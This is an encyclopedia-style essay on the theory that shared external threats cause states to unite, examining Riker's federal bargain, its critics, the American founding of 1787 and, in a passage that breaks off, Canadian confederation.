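# Common external threats as a cause of political unification

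## The claim that shared danger makes states unite

Political unification is the merging of separate states into one state with a common government, by consent or by force. Mergers by consent are rare, and a long-standing explanation for them is that the states united out of fear of an outside danger that none of them could meet alone. The best-known version is federal-bargain theory, which the American political scientist William Riker set out in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964) and revised in 1975. The broader common-enemy argument holds that people or states of any kind set aside their quarrels when something outside threatens them all. Its supporters have extended it from foreign armies to atomic weapons, pandemics and, in the 2020s, advanced AI.

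States that fear the same thing can join forces in several ways, most of which stop short of merging. An alliance is a promise between sovereign states to help each other in war, with no common government. France and Russia made one in 1894 out of fear of Germany, and each kept its own army, treasury and laws. A confederation is a lasting league whose common body acts mainly on the member governments, which keep their sovereignty. The Swiss cantons re-established one in 1815 under a treaty of mutual defence. In 1848, as Burgess recounts in *Comparative Federalism* (2006), they replaced it with a federation, a single state in which the central and regional governments each have the final say on some matters. The other way states come under a common government is conquest. In 221 BC the state of Qin defeated the last of its six rivals and ruled China as a single empire.

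These categories have no sharp boundaries. Riker's 1964 definition of a federation, which Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova quote in *Designing Federalism* (2004), has three parts: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level has at least one area in which it acts on its own authority, and some guarantee protects that autonomy. Very different arrangements fit this definition. Scholars count both Canada and Malaysia as federations, though in 1997 regional and local governments took in 52 per cent of all government revenue in Canada and 15 per cent in Malaysia.

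### Riker's bargain

Riker began with politicians rather than peoples, and assumed that they bargain rationally and strike a deal only when both sides expect to gain. He saw federation as "the main alternative to empire" for bringing large areas under one government. A politician who cannot take territory as an emperor would, or would rather not fight for it, has to offer its rulers something.

In what Riker called the federal bargain, would-be national leaders who see no way to gain territory without consent make an offer to officials of smaller governments. The officials give up part of their independence and keep the rest under a constitutional guarantee. In return, they get protection from an outside power or a share in whatever the larger state goes on to seize. Riker attached one condition to each side. Under the expansion condition, the leaders want to enlarge the territory they control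 without using force, usually to meet an outside threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. They want the territory, in Riker's phrase, "the better to lay taxes and raise armies". Under the military condition, the officials accept because of an outside military or diplomatic threat or opportunity.

The claim that a common threat causes unification is only half of what Riker proposed. Each of his two conditions can be met by either a threat or an opportunity for conquest, so his theory also covers states that unite in order to conquer.

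A formal model published sixty years later makes the arithmetic of such a deal visible. McDonald and Galambos (2024), in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*, set up a game among three polities, here called A, B and C. A may offer B a merger. If B accepts, A governs the new state, decides what its army is for, and taxes B's people more heavily than its own. C then decides whether to attack the state that contains B. Each polity has a population *l* and a stock of capital *d* that multiplies what its people produce, and independence is worth *d* × *l* to it. For B, the merger is worth

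*d* × [(1 − *t*) × *l*_B + (1 − *g*) × (*l*_B / (*l*_A + *l*_B)) × (*l*_A × *h* + *l*_B × *t*)]

where *h* is the rate at which A taxes itself, *t* the rate at which it taxes B, *g* the distance between the political aims of the two (from 0 to 1), and *d* the larger of their two capital stocks. The first term in the square brackets is what B's people keep for themselves. The second is their share of the common defence, marked down because the army serves A's purposes.

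In an invented example, A and B each have 1,000 people and capital of 1, with *h* at 30 per cent, *t* at 40 per cent and *g* at 0.2. Independence is worth 1,000 to B. In a union, B's people would keep 600 and receive half of a defence budget of 700, less a fifth, which comes to 280. The total is 880, so B refuses, although A's people would have gained by moving from 1,000 to 1,050. Now suppose that C is likely to attack. The merged state would have a military strength of 700, while B alone, taxing itself at 30 per cent, would have 300. If the larger force deters C, and if B expects a lone war with C to leave it with less than 880, B accepts the union, giving up 120 in return for protection. B would also join without any enemy if A's capital were 1.2, because the union would then be worth 1,056 to it.

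McDonald and Galambos ran this game thousands of times on randomly generated polities. Mergers under threat of war were 2.5 to 5 times as likely as mergers for economic gain. That supports the logic of Riker's bargain, but it is weak evidence about history. Defence is the only public good in the model, so a union cannot offer roads, courts or a currency. B must also either merge with A or face C alone, whereas real governments can nearly always form an alliance instead. *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) criticizes Riker for not asking why states under threat sometimes federate and sometimes only ally.

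### The test, and Birch's amendment

Riker took his two conditions from what he called the "bargain invented at Philadelphia", the American constitution of 1787, and then looked for them in 18 existing federations and nine earlier ones that had failed. He concluded that both conditions were necessary, and claimed to have at least partially verified a theory of how federations begin.

Antony Birch soon made the first important amendment to the theory. He reviewed it against events in Nigeria, East Africa and Malaysia, and found that leaders there had worried about dangers at home as well as abroad. He widened the conditions to include a desire to deter internal threats, and a willingness on the other side to have them deterred. Riker accepted the change in his chapter on federalism for the *Handbook of Political Science* (1975).

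Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1975 chapter, outlines the revised theory. According to the notes, Riker listed four features of every federation since 1787: an earlier federation to copy, some previous association among the members (often as parts of one empire), and his own expansion and military conditions. He did not treat the first as a requirement because the United States had had no model, and he set aside the second because nobody had given a logical reason why it should be needed. He then restated his central hypothesis that every successful federation must have begun amid a significant threat, external or internal, or a significant opportunity for aggression, and that only a bigger government could have dealt with the threat or carried out the aggression. He added that a federation breaks up only when no significant threat remains, and becomes a unitary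 state only where loyalty to the provinces is fairly weak.

In this revision, Riker admitted internal threats and so gave up the idea that the danger has to come from outside, which the common-enemy argument needs. He also made the hypothesis depend on the phrase about a bigger government. In principle, this answers the question about alliances, because the theory does not predict a federation where an alliance would have been enough. But someone has to judge in each case whether an alliance would have been enough. The easiest evidence to use is whether the states federated, and using that evidence guarantees that the theory passes the test.

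### A condition that fits every union

S. Rufus Davis, in *The Federal Principle* (1978), attacked Riker's "quasi-scientific style" and dismissed the two conditions as "a mere truism". He argued that all communities that seek strength in association consider security to some degree. The concern may be dominant or remote and vague, and parties to the same union may feel it very differently, so its presence at the birth of each federation is almost uninformative. Preston King reached a similar verdict in *Federalism and Federation* (1982). He found the threat condition "intuitively attractive" but imprecise and ultimately trivial, and thought there were far too few cases to justify Riker's certainty. He pointed out that a historian can always play up a threat where a federation formed and play it down where one collapsed. States may also federate from fear of outsiders or of one another, and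 if both count, almost any fear satisfies the condition.

Singapore's case supports King's argument. According to the student notes, Riker held that the politicians who brought Singapore into Malaysia had wasted their energy because the necessary conditions were absent. Yet an external military threat is easy to find in this case, since Indonesia waged an armed campaign against Malaysia from 1963 to 1966. Singapore left the federation during that campaign, in August 1965.

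Wikisum also argues that Riker, who looked at federations and asked whether the conditions had been present, should have looked as well for places where the conditions held and asked whether a federation followed. His sample includes no states that shared a danger but never federated. Its nine failures are federations that formed and later broke down.

Riker was right to examine the unions that did happen, because necessity is a claim about those cases. But how much his finding means depends on how common threats are among neighbouring states in general. If 95 out of every 100 groups of neighbouring states face some threat that a determined historian could point to, there is a 40 per cent chance that 18 groups picked at random will all face one, even if threats have no influence on unions. If only half of all groups faced a threat, the chance would drop to about one in 260,000. Riker's result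 is therefore striking if significant threats are uncommon and close to worthless if they are everywhere. Studying federations alone cannot show how common they are.

Even if the conditions fit every union, danger still helps to explain mergers if states that stay separate often lack a security motive. Davis and King did more damage to Riker's narrower claim that military danger distinguishes federations from other kinds of union. Burgess separates the desire for union from the decision to make that union federal, and a threat may explain the desire without explaining the choice of a federal form.

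Burgess uses Switzerland as his example. In 1291 three Alpine communities, Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden, formed a league of mutual defence against the house of Habsburg. The league had eight members by 1353 and thirteen by 1513. It survived four religious wars among its members and lasted until 1798, when the upheaval that followed the French Revolution ended it. For five centuries, outside danger produced no closer union than a league. The cantons formed a federation in 1848, a year after the Protestant cantons defeated seven Catholic cantons that had tried to secede. Burgess grants that this civil war meets Riker's military condition, at least as Birch widened it. But he also reports other causes that Wolf Linder identified: new industrial elites who wanted to remove trade barriers between the cantons, the spread of democratic ideas since 1789, and pressure from foreign powers. Foreign pressure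 had already existed in 1291, so it can hardly explain by itself why the cantons changed from a league to a state when they did.

Burgess also questions the word "bargain". Riker's account requires two distinct parties, national leaders who offer the bargain and regional officials who accept it, but at most founding conventions the same people play both parts. A delegate may govern a province, belong to a party that spans several provinces and hope for a post in the new capital, and no record will show in which capacity he voted. The future national leaders also do not always make the first move. These doubts weaken Riker's account less than those of Davis and King do, because a deal can be real even when the people making it have both national and regional roles. Still, a historian should find out who proposed a union and who resisted it before calling it a bargain.

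### Nigeria in 1954

Riker counted Nigeria, which became a federation in 1954, among the cases that supported his claim. He identified the external threat as the expansionist ambitions of Ghana and its leader, Kwame Nkrumah. Babalola (2013), in *The origins of Nigerian federalism*, argues that this threat cannot explain why Nigeria became a federation.

The dates alone make Riker's coding of Nigeria doubtful. In 1954 Nigeria and Ghana, then called the Gold Coast, were both British colonies. Ghana had a far smaller population than Nigeria, and Nkrumah was its prime minister under a British governor, with independence still three years away. For Riker's coding to be right, Nigerian politicians must have given up some of their independence because they feared an attack by another British colony.

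Nigeria also doesn't fit Riker's bargain, in which separate governments join into a larger one. Britain had already combined two protectorates into Nigeria and governed it as a unit. As Babalola explains in *The Political Economy of Federalism in Nigeria*, federation divided this unitary state into three regions, Northern, Western and Eastern, each with one dominant ethnic group and many minorities. The British promoted the plan, hoping that regions with different resources would complement each other. Nigerian leaders backed it because they thought a federal system would better protect the many interests of a country with more than 350 ethnic groups. Babalola borrows a distinction from the political scientist Alfred Stepan between federations in which small units "come together", as in America, and those whose founders want to "hold together" a country that already exists. Nobody gains territory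 in the second kind, so Riker's expansion condition does not apply.

Riker noticed part of this himself, remarking in 1964 that Nigeria was the only federation of former British territories that had not formed by uniting separate colonies too weak to survive alone. He still listed it as a confirming case. Birch's amendment fits Nigeria better, because the regions feared domination by one another and the North was larger than the other two combined. But this is the kind of mutual fear that King warned about, and if it counts as the threat, Nigeria is no longer evidence about external danger.

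### What is left of the theory

Critics can reject Riker's claim about threats without rejecting the rest of his theory, though they often reject both. He argued that a federation is a deal among particular politicians, each with something to win or lose, and that any explanation has to start from their incentives. He also argued that military danger makes the deal worth striking. Nigeria is strong evidence against the argument about danger but hardly weakens the argument about incentives, since Nigerian and British politicians plainly had their own reasons for wanting regions. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, likewise treats Riker's method, the search for general statements that evidence can test, as a contribution separate from his claim about the military origins of federations.

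In *Designing Federalism*, Filippov and colleagues take the decision to federate as given and use the theory of incentives to study what keeps a federation alive afterwards. They argue that a constitution cannot enforce itself. Its clauses on the powers of the regions or the supremacy of federal law are "parchment barriers" unless politicians find it in their own interest to obey them, so the shape of party systems and elections can matter as much as the federal clauses. They note that Americans settled whether federal law stood above state law only by fighting a civil war. On this view, bargaining continues for as long as the federation lasts, whatever brought its members together.

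This is a good defence of Riker, but it gives up the part of his theory about outside danger. Joseph Parent tried to save that part by narrowing it.

### Parent's three properties

Parent writes in the realist tradition, which explains world politics by states' competition for security. States commonly balance against a stronger power by arming or finding allies. In *Uniting States* (2011), Parent argues that voluntary unions are balancing coalitions of last resort, which states enter only when they face an unusual kind of threat, one that is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz 2019). Parent's cases are the United States, Switzerland, the union of Sweden and Norway, Simón Bolívar's Gran Colombia and the European Union. Schwartz disputes this choice of cases in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (2019).

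Each of the three adjectives rules out a less drastic response than merging. The intensity of the danger, for example, has to fall between two extremes. If the danger is mild, a government can enlarge its own army or sign a treaty, and it has no reason to hand over its powers. If the danger is overwhelming, governments have no time to negotiate a constitution, and each is tempted to make its own terms with the aggressor before the others do.

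How long governments expect a threat to last matters because union is hard to undo. A state that has given up its army and its power to tax cannot easily take them back, whereas an alliance can lapse. Governments that expect a danger to pass in five years will want an alliance for those five years. If they see no end to the danger, they have to worry every year that their allies will desert them, and a common government begins to look safer.

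A threat is symmetrical if it falls about equally on all the states that might unite. If one state borders the aggressor and its neighbour lies behind a mountain range, the sheltered state would gain a dangerous frontier by merging. It can instead let the exposed state do the fighting, or sell its help at a high price. A symmetrical threat removes this temptation because no state can shelter behind another. A bookseller's summary of Parent's book describes the states that unite as "painted into the same corner".

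He and Riker disagree about symmetry. In Riker's account, the state that offers union may want territory, while only the state that accepts is afraid. The mergers under threat in McDonald and Galambos's model are also asymmetric, with a weak polity buying protection from a stronger one. If such unions turn out to be common in history, then symmetry is either not required or required only for unions between equals.

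Parent's version is easier to refute than Riker's, which is a major strength. A short, mild or one-sided danger no longer counts as support, so Nkrumah's Ghana would be excluded. Its weakness is the word "optimally". Unless someone can say in advance how intense a threat must be, the argument becomes circular again, because any threat that failed to unite its targets was by definition too strong or too weak.

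### A prediction and four open questions

According to Wikisum, Riker used his theory in the 1975 chapter to predict that the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. He predicted the same of a world federation. He called it "perverse idealism" to expect federations to form because they would relieve economic problems. Wikisum's student contributors judged the European prediction "flat wrong", since the Union had moved a long way towards federalism for economic reasons after the Soviet threat disappeared.

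It is too early to say that Riker's prediction about Europe has failed. The European Union's institutions have the final say on some matters, including trade policy, and that might be enough to meet his loose definition of a federation. But the members have kept their armies and most of their taxes, and they remain separate states. If a federation has to be one state, the prediction still stands. His prediction about the world is also unsettled, and it is bolder because humanity as a whole has no foreign power to fear.

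Riker's argument has to be tested against particular unions, including some that failed. If a threat is necessary, the founders of every voluntary federation should have faced serious danger, and one clear exception would disprove the claim. Whether a threat is sufficient can be tested only with cases missing from Riker's sample, in which states shared an enemy for decades and stayed separate. Each union must also be shown to have come from a bargain that governments were free to refuse, because an imperial power or a dominant member can impose a federal constitution much as a conqueror imposes a unitary one. Since Birch's amendment, it has also been unclear whether the danger must come from outside. If civil war, rebellion or the members' fear of one another can also lead states to unite, then a common enemy is only one source of union among several, and possibly not the main one.

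## The American union of 1787

Riker derived his two conditions from the founding of the United States, so the American case should fit them better than any other. Thirteen states gave a common government control over their tariffs and treaties, and most of their control over war, without being forced to by a conqueror. They bordered British and Spanish territory, but they united in peacetime, four years after Britain had recognised their independence, and many Americans denied that anyone was threatening them.

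### A Congress that could only ask

The states already had a common body, Congress. In November 1777, during the war of independence against Britain, Congress adopted the Articles of Confederation, and the last state ratified them in March 1781. Each state had one vote in Congress, which could declare war, make treaties and decide how much money and how many soldiers the common defence required. Congress could not tax anyone, so it sent each state a request, called a requisition, for a quota of the money. It had no courts or officers who could make a state pay.

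The states were formally obliged to give Congress the money it requested, but in practice they paid what they found convenient. In one requisition, held in the digital archive Documenting the American South, Congress asked for $3,777,062, including $645,843 from Virginia and $40,405 from Georgia, and described the demand as "obligatory on the States". The magazine *Financial History* (2017) estimates that the states met about half of their quotas in 1781 and 1782. According to *The Confederation*, an encyclopedia article, Robert Morris, who ran Congress's finances, reported that the states had sent only 15 per cent of the $10 million requested in 1782 and 1783.

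These periods only partly overlap, and the two figures may also count different things. States sometimes claimed credit for payments that brought Congress no cash. When Congress stopped paying interest on its domestic debt in 1782, Pennsylvania gave its own citizens state certificates instead. It then took the certificates back as tax payments and, as *Financial History* (2015) explains, counted them towards its quota.

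Congress also sought its own income. In February 1781 it asked for the power to collect a duty on imports, which required the consent of all thirteen states. That request finally failed in December 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), and Congress made a new one in April 1783. The second request had also failed by 1786. Each fell short by a single vote, according to Macmillan's *The War Debt and the Newburgh Conspiracy*.

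Congress had little to defend the frontiers with. A North Carolina newspaper, quoted by the historian Jonathan Marshall in *Empire or Liberty* (1980), reported "four or five hundred troops" along the Ohio River, badly paid and close to disbanding. Britain still occupied northern forts that it had promised to give up in the peace treaty of 1783, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats, and North African pirates held American sailors whom Congress could not afford to ransom. The states made matters worse by breaking treaties that Congress had signed, and several gave Britain an excuse to keep the forts by ignoring parts of the peace treaty.

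### Danger from abroad

The best-known case for a stronger union is *The Federalist*, a series of 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius. They wrote to persuade New York to ratify the constitution that a convention in Philadelphia had just drafted. Essays 3 to 8 deal with the dangers of disunion. Jay, who was Congress's secretary for foreign affairs, wrote essays 3 to 5, and Hamilton wrote essays 6 to 8.

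In *The Federalist Papers No. 3*, Jay first considered wars that Americans might provoke. A foreign power has a just cause for war if Americans break a treaty or attack its people, and he argued that thirteen governments would do both more often than one. They would interpret the same treaty differently, and a state might break one for a local gain that did not matter to the others. Jay added that the weak federal government had not yet provoked any Indian wars, whereas individual states had provoked several.

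In *The Federalist Papers No. 4*, Jay argued that other wars would come from greed or rivalry. He noted that American merchants were taking business from Europeans in the fisheries, in shipping, and in trade with China and India. He expected European governments to look for pretexts to attack, and to find them more easily if America looked weak. A single government, he argued, could train the militia on one plan and send the whole country's resources to whichever part was under attack.

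Jay also addressed why threatened states should merge rather than form an alliance, a question that Riker's critics later said Riker had neglected. Jay doubted that allies would help, since an invader could promise to leave them alone and they might not mind seeing a neighbour weakened. Even willing allies would have to agree on how many men and how much money each should send, who would command, and who would make peace. The states had ignored requisitions from Congress, which gave people reason to take these problems seriously.

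Jay's essays are strong evidence that at least some founders thought as Riker's theory says they did. They fit Parent's version less well, because the threat was not symmetrical. Jay pointed out that Spanish and British territory bordered some states and not others. He used this to argue for union, saying that the border states were the most likely to start a war in a moment of anger and that a national government could restrain them. But a sheltered state could as easily have concluded that it was safer not to join them.

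### Danger from one another

Jay argued in *The Federalist Papers No. 5* that if the union broke up into three or four confederacies, they would soon fear one another more than they feared distant Europe, and would become "formidable only to each other". One of them, probably the northern one, would outgrow the rest. The others would envy it and try to hold it back, and it would come to distrust them in turn. Because the confederacies would sell different goods to different countries, they would also make different friends abroad, and each might invite in a European power as protection against its neighbours.

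In *Federalist No. 6*, Hamilton called quarrels among the states a danger of a "perhaps, still more alarming kind" than foreign attack. He rejected the idea that trading republics do not fight, noting that Athens and Carthage were trading republics and fought as often as the monarchies around them. His *Federalist No. 7* lists what Americans would fight about. Several states claimed the same western land, and Connecticut and Pennsylvania had already clashed over the Wyoming Valley. New York taxed imports that people in Connecticut and New Jersey bought, in effect taxing its neighbours. The states would also have to divide the war debt, and Hamilton thought no method would satisfy them all.

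*The Federalist 8*, Hamilton's essay on the consequences of disunion, contains an early account of what scholars now call a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe. At first the states would have no professional armies or fortresses, so the populous ones would overrun the small ones. The small states would then raise standing armies and give their executives more power. This would make them stronger than larger neighbours that relied on militia, and the larger states would copy them. Soon every state would have a permanent army, and people living in constant fear of invasion would learn to obey it. Hamilton wrote that "to be more safe", they would "become willing to run the risk of being less free".

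He argued that union would prevent this by making America something like an island. Britain had kept its liberty because the sea and the navy meant it did not need a large army at home. A united America would be just as fortunate, since Europe was far away and the European colonies nearby were too weak to do serious harm.

That last step is awkward for Riker's argument. Hamilton's case for union in this essay depends on the foreign danger being small. If Britain and Spain had been about to invade, even a united America would have needed the large army that he was promising to avoid. In this part of the argument, the states had no common enemy. Hamilton feared a war between the states themselves, which only disunion would bring about, and the purpose of the union was to prevent it.

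### The Anti-Federalist reply

Supporters of the Constitution called themselves Federalists, and its opponents became known as Anti-Federalists. The opponents never agreed on a programme, but Marshall, who gathered their speeches and pamphlets on foreign affairs, finds that most of them expected no foreign attack and thought a powerful central government a greater threat to liberty than any invader.

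Patrick Henry, who led the opposition to the proposed Constitution in Virginia, told the state's ratifying convention on 7 June 1788 that Virginians were "surrounded by no real dangers" and that "Fear is the passion of slaves". On 4 June, according to *The Virginia Convention*, he had said that citizens' minds were "at perfect repose" a year earlier, and he blamed the Constitution for their alarm since then.

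Others went through the supposed enemies one by one, as Marshall recounts. James Monroe pointed to 3,000 miles of ocean and said that only Britain and Spain, which had neighboring colonies, could be dangerous. William Grayson said that Spain had helped America get a treaty with Morocco and that its forces were too scattered to attack. He mocked warnings of war between the states by imagining Carolinians riding into Virginia on alligators. A writer signing as "A Newport Man" noted that Dutch lenders, "the most cautious people on earth", had just lent a million guilders to a Congress that supposedly had no credit.

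Opponents of the Constitution found the British forts harder to dismiss. "A Newport Man" replied that Britain held them by force and would not leave even if Americans paid their debts. John Lansing of New York added that no American government could soon afford a navy, so a war to recover the forts was impossible. Both critics raised sensible objections to the Federalists' remedy, but they conceded that foreign troops were on American soil and that the confederation could not remove them.

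The Anti-Federalists' other argument was about power at home. "Brutus", whom Marshall identifies as the New York politician Robert Yates, warned that Julius Caesar and Oliver Cromwell had used their armies to overthrow the republics they served. Henry argued on 5 June that the opening words "We, the people" instead of "We, the states" showed that the Constitution would create one consolidated government. The University of Louisville's *On Union, Disunion, and the Extended Republic* relates that "Centinel", who wrote in Pennsylvania, was willing to grant for the sake of argument that separate states would fight one another more often, but he still opposed the Constitution. Lansing reasoned that the worst a conqueror could do was to impose rulers whom Americans had not chosen. He believed the Constitution was certain to have the same result, so he preferred the risk of conquest.

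This opposition does not refute Riker, whose military condition covers only those who accept the bargain. He would expect people who saw no threat to vote no. It is harder to tell whether Federalists wanted a union because they were afraid or talked about fear because they wanted a union. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* reads ratification as a verdict that external threats outweighed internal ones, but the votes don't support so strong a conclusion. Virginia ratified by 89 to 79, as Teaching American History's *Remarks at Virginia Ratifying Convention* records, so six delegates changing sides would have reversed the result. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The "Security Dilemma" and the Constitution of 1787* (2023) argues instead that both sides wanted a stronger union, and that the Federalists won by turning a debate about one particular text into a choice between union and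 disunion.

Fear of foreigners seems to explain only some of the states' votes on the Constitution, because the most exposed states were not always the keenest to ratify. Georgia, which bordered Spanish Florida and was fighting the Creek nation, ratified unanimously. But New York, which had British garrisons on its territory, ratified by only 30 votes to 27, while New Jersey and Delaware, which had no foreign frontier, were unanimous. Concern about New York's import duties may better explain New Jersey's support.

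### Why not during the war?

Timing is a more serious problem for Riker's argument than the ratification votes. The states were in far greater danger between 1775 and 1783, when British armies captured New York, Philadelphia and Charleston, than in the following four years. If a military threat pushes states to merge, they should have merged during the war. Instead they formed a confederation, which took them more than three years to ratify. The Philadelphia convention met in May 1787, three and a half years after the last British troops had left New York City.

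Parent can answer this because his version excludes threats that are too intense or that states expect to pass, and the American war may have been both. However, Congress was able to write a constitution of sorts during the fighting, in 1777, and it chose a weak one. The states also had a powerful ally once France joined the war in 1778, so they may have had less need for a closer union than the scale of the fighting suggests.

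A better defence of Riker is that the states learned from the war. They had tried to fight as a league and had seen their army go unpaid. In the Virginia convention, Madison argued that foreign powers knew Congress could not tax and might attack for that reason. On this reading, leaders in 1787 were using that experience to prepare for another war. This may well be true, but it makes the experience of a failed league as important as the threat. States facing the same threat without that experience might not unite.

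The voting rule also mattered. Congress asked for its import duty during the war, and nearly every state agreed, but approval had to be unanimous. If nine states had been enough, Congress would have had a steady income, and the pressure for a new constitution would probably have been much weaker. The Philadelphia delegates declared that their plan would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Union came in 1788 rather than 1782 partly because its supporters stopped asking for unanimity.

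### Debt, trade and rebellion

Most of the money Congress asked for in the 1780s was for debts. The requisition of 1785 was for $3 million, four times the previous year's. According to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*, 30 per cent was for running the government, 30 per cent for foreign lenders and 40 per cent for Americans who held government bonds. Bondholders had a reason to want a government that could tax, whether or not they feared Spain. But the country had borrowed to fight Britain, and a government that defaulted would struggle to borrow for another war.

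There is a stronger case that trade started the process. Congress could not regulate foreign commerce, so Britain could shut American ships out of its colonies and play one state's tariffs off against another's. Complaints about this led to a meeting at Annapolis in 1786, whose delegates called for the Philadelphia convention. In 1827, Chief Justice John Marshall doubted that any other weakness of the old government had done more to bring about the new one. Even Anti-Federalists largely agreed. Monroe wanted to give Congress full control over commerce, and "Centinel" blamed this gap for every evil that a more energetic government could cure.

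Their agreement also shows the limits of the economic explanation. Monroe and Richard Henry Lee thought that a power over trade, with its import duty, would pay for what Congress needed. Adding this power to the Articles would have dealt with most complaints about commerce and debt while leaving the confederation in place. The Constitution went much further and let Congress tax people directly and raise armies. Madison defended direct taxation mainly as a means of national defence. So even if the delegates met for economic reasons, military motives help to explain why they asked for so much.

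Those military motives included fear of rebellion at home. In August 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts, facing heavy taxes, began the uprising known as Shays's Rebellion. Congress tried and failed to raise troops against them that autumn. This motive fits Riker's theory only as Birch amended it, because the farmers were not an outside enemy.

The legal scholars David Golove and Daniel Hulsebosch argue that Americans adopted the Constitution so that European states would accept their country as an equal. In their view, a government that kept its treaties and paid its debts would earn respect. This overlaps with Jay's argument about just causes of war, but it presents foreign powers less as enemies than as a group that Americans wanted to join.

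Riker can also appeal to opportunity, which his theory accepts as a motive for union. Jonathan Marshall reads Jay's complaints about the Mississippi and the St Lawrence as "an argument not for national security, but rather for national destiny". Both rivers led into land that Americans hoped to settle. If Marshall is right, some Federalists wanted a union that could expand across the continent, and the bargain of 1787 meets Riker's conditions even if the danger of invasion was slight. The case would then support federal-bargain theory but provide almost no evidence that shared danger unites states.

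### Deudney's Philadelphian system

The political scientist Daniel Deudney builds his explanation on the fear that Hamilton expressed in *The Federalist 8*. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argues that people need protection from both attack by other states and despotism at home. Theorists of international relations usually recognise only two ways of organising power: anarchy, in which states have no common authority over them and live with the risk of war, and hierarchy, in which a single authority keeps the peace and may become a tyrant. Deudney thinks the founders found a third, which he calls negarchy. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, quotes his definition of it as "the arrangement of institutions necessary to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy".

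Under the Constitution, the states gave up the right to make treaties and wage war, which removed the usual reasons for fighting one another. They kept their militias, so the central government never had a monopoly of legitimate force. Every state had an equal vote in the Senate. Delegates at Philadelphia considered having two executives, like the consuls of ancient Rome, and settled on one president because an army in the field needs a single commander. The president would command the army, but only Congress could declare war or fund it.

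On Riker's theory, a federation should be less likely to form or survive without a military threat. On Deudney's, states can unite when outsiders are far away, as long as the states are close enough to threaten one another. A severe and lasting foreign threat would damage such a union, because the centre would need a large army and would outgrow the restraints on it. The two also expect different kinds of government. Riker's national leaders want a centre that can tax and raise armies, while Deudney's founders want one too weak to oppress anyone.

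The peacetime founding, the insistence on state militias and the way the union broke up all fit Deudney's account better. For decades Congress admitted new states in pairs, one slave and one free, to keep a balance in the Senate. Then Minnesota and Oregon entered in succession as free states, and many Southerners concluded that they could never recover their position. Riker's rule that federations break up only when no significant threat remains is consistent with the secession of 1860 and 1861, since no foreign power threatened the United States. But the rule does not explain why the country split between North and South, or why it split then.

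Deudney's evidence has a weakness too. He treats Publius as a single voice and the authoritative guide to the Constitution's meaning, although three politicians wrote the essays to win a vote. Hamilton had good reason to tell New Yorkers who hated standing armies that union would spare them one. The essays contain Jay's warnings about Britain and Spain, so they can also be read as support for Riker's theory.

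Deudney also denies that the union was a real state before 1861, and dates the end of the Philadelphian system to the Civil War. If he is right, the thirteen states agreed only to a partial merger in 1787, and the Civil War completed it. Riker's model case of unification by consent would then have depended substantially on force.

The disagreement is also relevant to Riker's prediction about a world federation. Deudney's argument does not require outsiders, only states that can do one another intolerable harm, and in *Bounding Power* he concludes that nuclear weapons have put the whole world in that position. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, however, Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the claim that the American arrangement could work between nations.

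## Canada, Australia, Germany and Italy: how much did outside threats explain?

Americans in 1787 could not agree on whether anyone was threatening them, so their union doesn't settle whether a threat is necessary. Canada in 1867 and Australia in 1901 are better tests, because both became federations mainly through negotiation and Britain already provided most of their defence. Germany and Italy, which unified between 1859 and 1871, clearly faced foreign danger, but armies did much of the uniting, and it is doubtful whether the states that joined had made a bargain at all.

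### Canada and the American army

Riker thought Canada met both his conditions "very clearly". He wrote that the Canadians federated during a brief period in the 1860s when the United States "seemed an immediate threat to Canada". Burgess, who quotes both remarks, rejects the claim.

The colonies of British North America did have reason to fear an attack from the United States. In 1861, the first year of the American Civil War, a Northern warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Southern envoys. Britain sent about 11,000 soldiers across the Atlantic in case of war. In October 1864 Southern agents crossed from Canada into Vermont and robbed the banks of St Albans, which enraged the North. When the Civil War ended in April 1865, the North had about a million men under arms. Some Irish veterans joined the Fenians, a movement that hoped to free Ireland by attacking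 Britain's colonies. Fenian bands crossed the border in 1866.

The plan for union was older than most of these dangers. The Canadian politician Alexander Galt proposed a federation of the colonies in 1858, when the United States was at peace. Delegates drafted the terms at Quebec in October 1864, while the Northern army was still fighting the South. The fear of invasion peaked after that, so it can better explain why people accepted the plan than why politicians drew it up.

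The Fenian threat may have mattered most in New Brunswick, whose voters rejected the plan in 1865 and accepted it in 1866. An old provincial history on the website Electric Canadian credits the threat with making union more acceptable there. According to the same history, the colony's governor, Arthur Gordon, opposed union until his superiors in London rebuked him, and then worked for it. British pressure and the Fenian threat acted on New Brunswick in the same months, so we cannot tell from the vote how much the Fenians contributed.

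### A logjam in the assembly

Textbooks usually begin their accounts of Canadian unification with politics inside the Province of Canada, the largest of the colonies. Britain created the province in 1841 by joining Upper Canada, now Ontario, to mainly French-speaking Lower Canada, now Quebec. Each half elected the same number of members to a single assembly. By 1861 Upper Canada had 1.4 million people and Lower Canada 1.1 million, and Upper Canadians were demanding seats in proportion to population.

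George Brown led that campaign. His *Speech in the Confederation Debates* of February 1865, which the Macdonald-Laurier Institute reissued in 2017, begins its list of the union's benefits with a remedy for unequal representation. He complained that Upper Canada paid three or four pounds in revenue for every pound from Lower Canada, and he warned against going back to "perpetual ministerial crises". In the extracts published as *George Brown on Reciprocity and American Military Might*, he also argued that a union could face the end of the colonies' trade treaty with the United States "without alarm", but his quarrel of fifteen years was with Lower Canada.

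Ged Martin (1993), in *Faction and Fiction in Canada's Great Coalition of 1864*, argues that the deadlock between Upper and Lower Canada was already about to break, although the usual account is that only a union of all the colonies could break it. Since 1854 a simple majority had been enough to redistribute the assembly's 130 seats, so if all 65 Upper Canadian members voted together, they needed only one vote from Lower Canada. On 14 March 1864 the assembly voted by 82 to 25 against keeping the two halves' representation equal forever, and 28 of the 82 were from Lower Canada.

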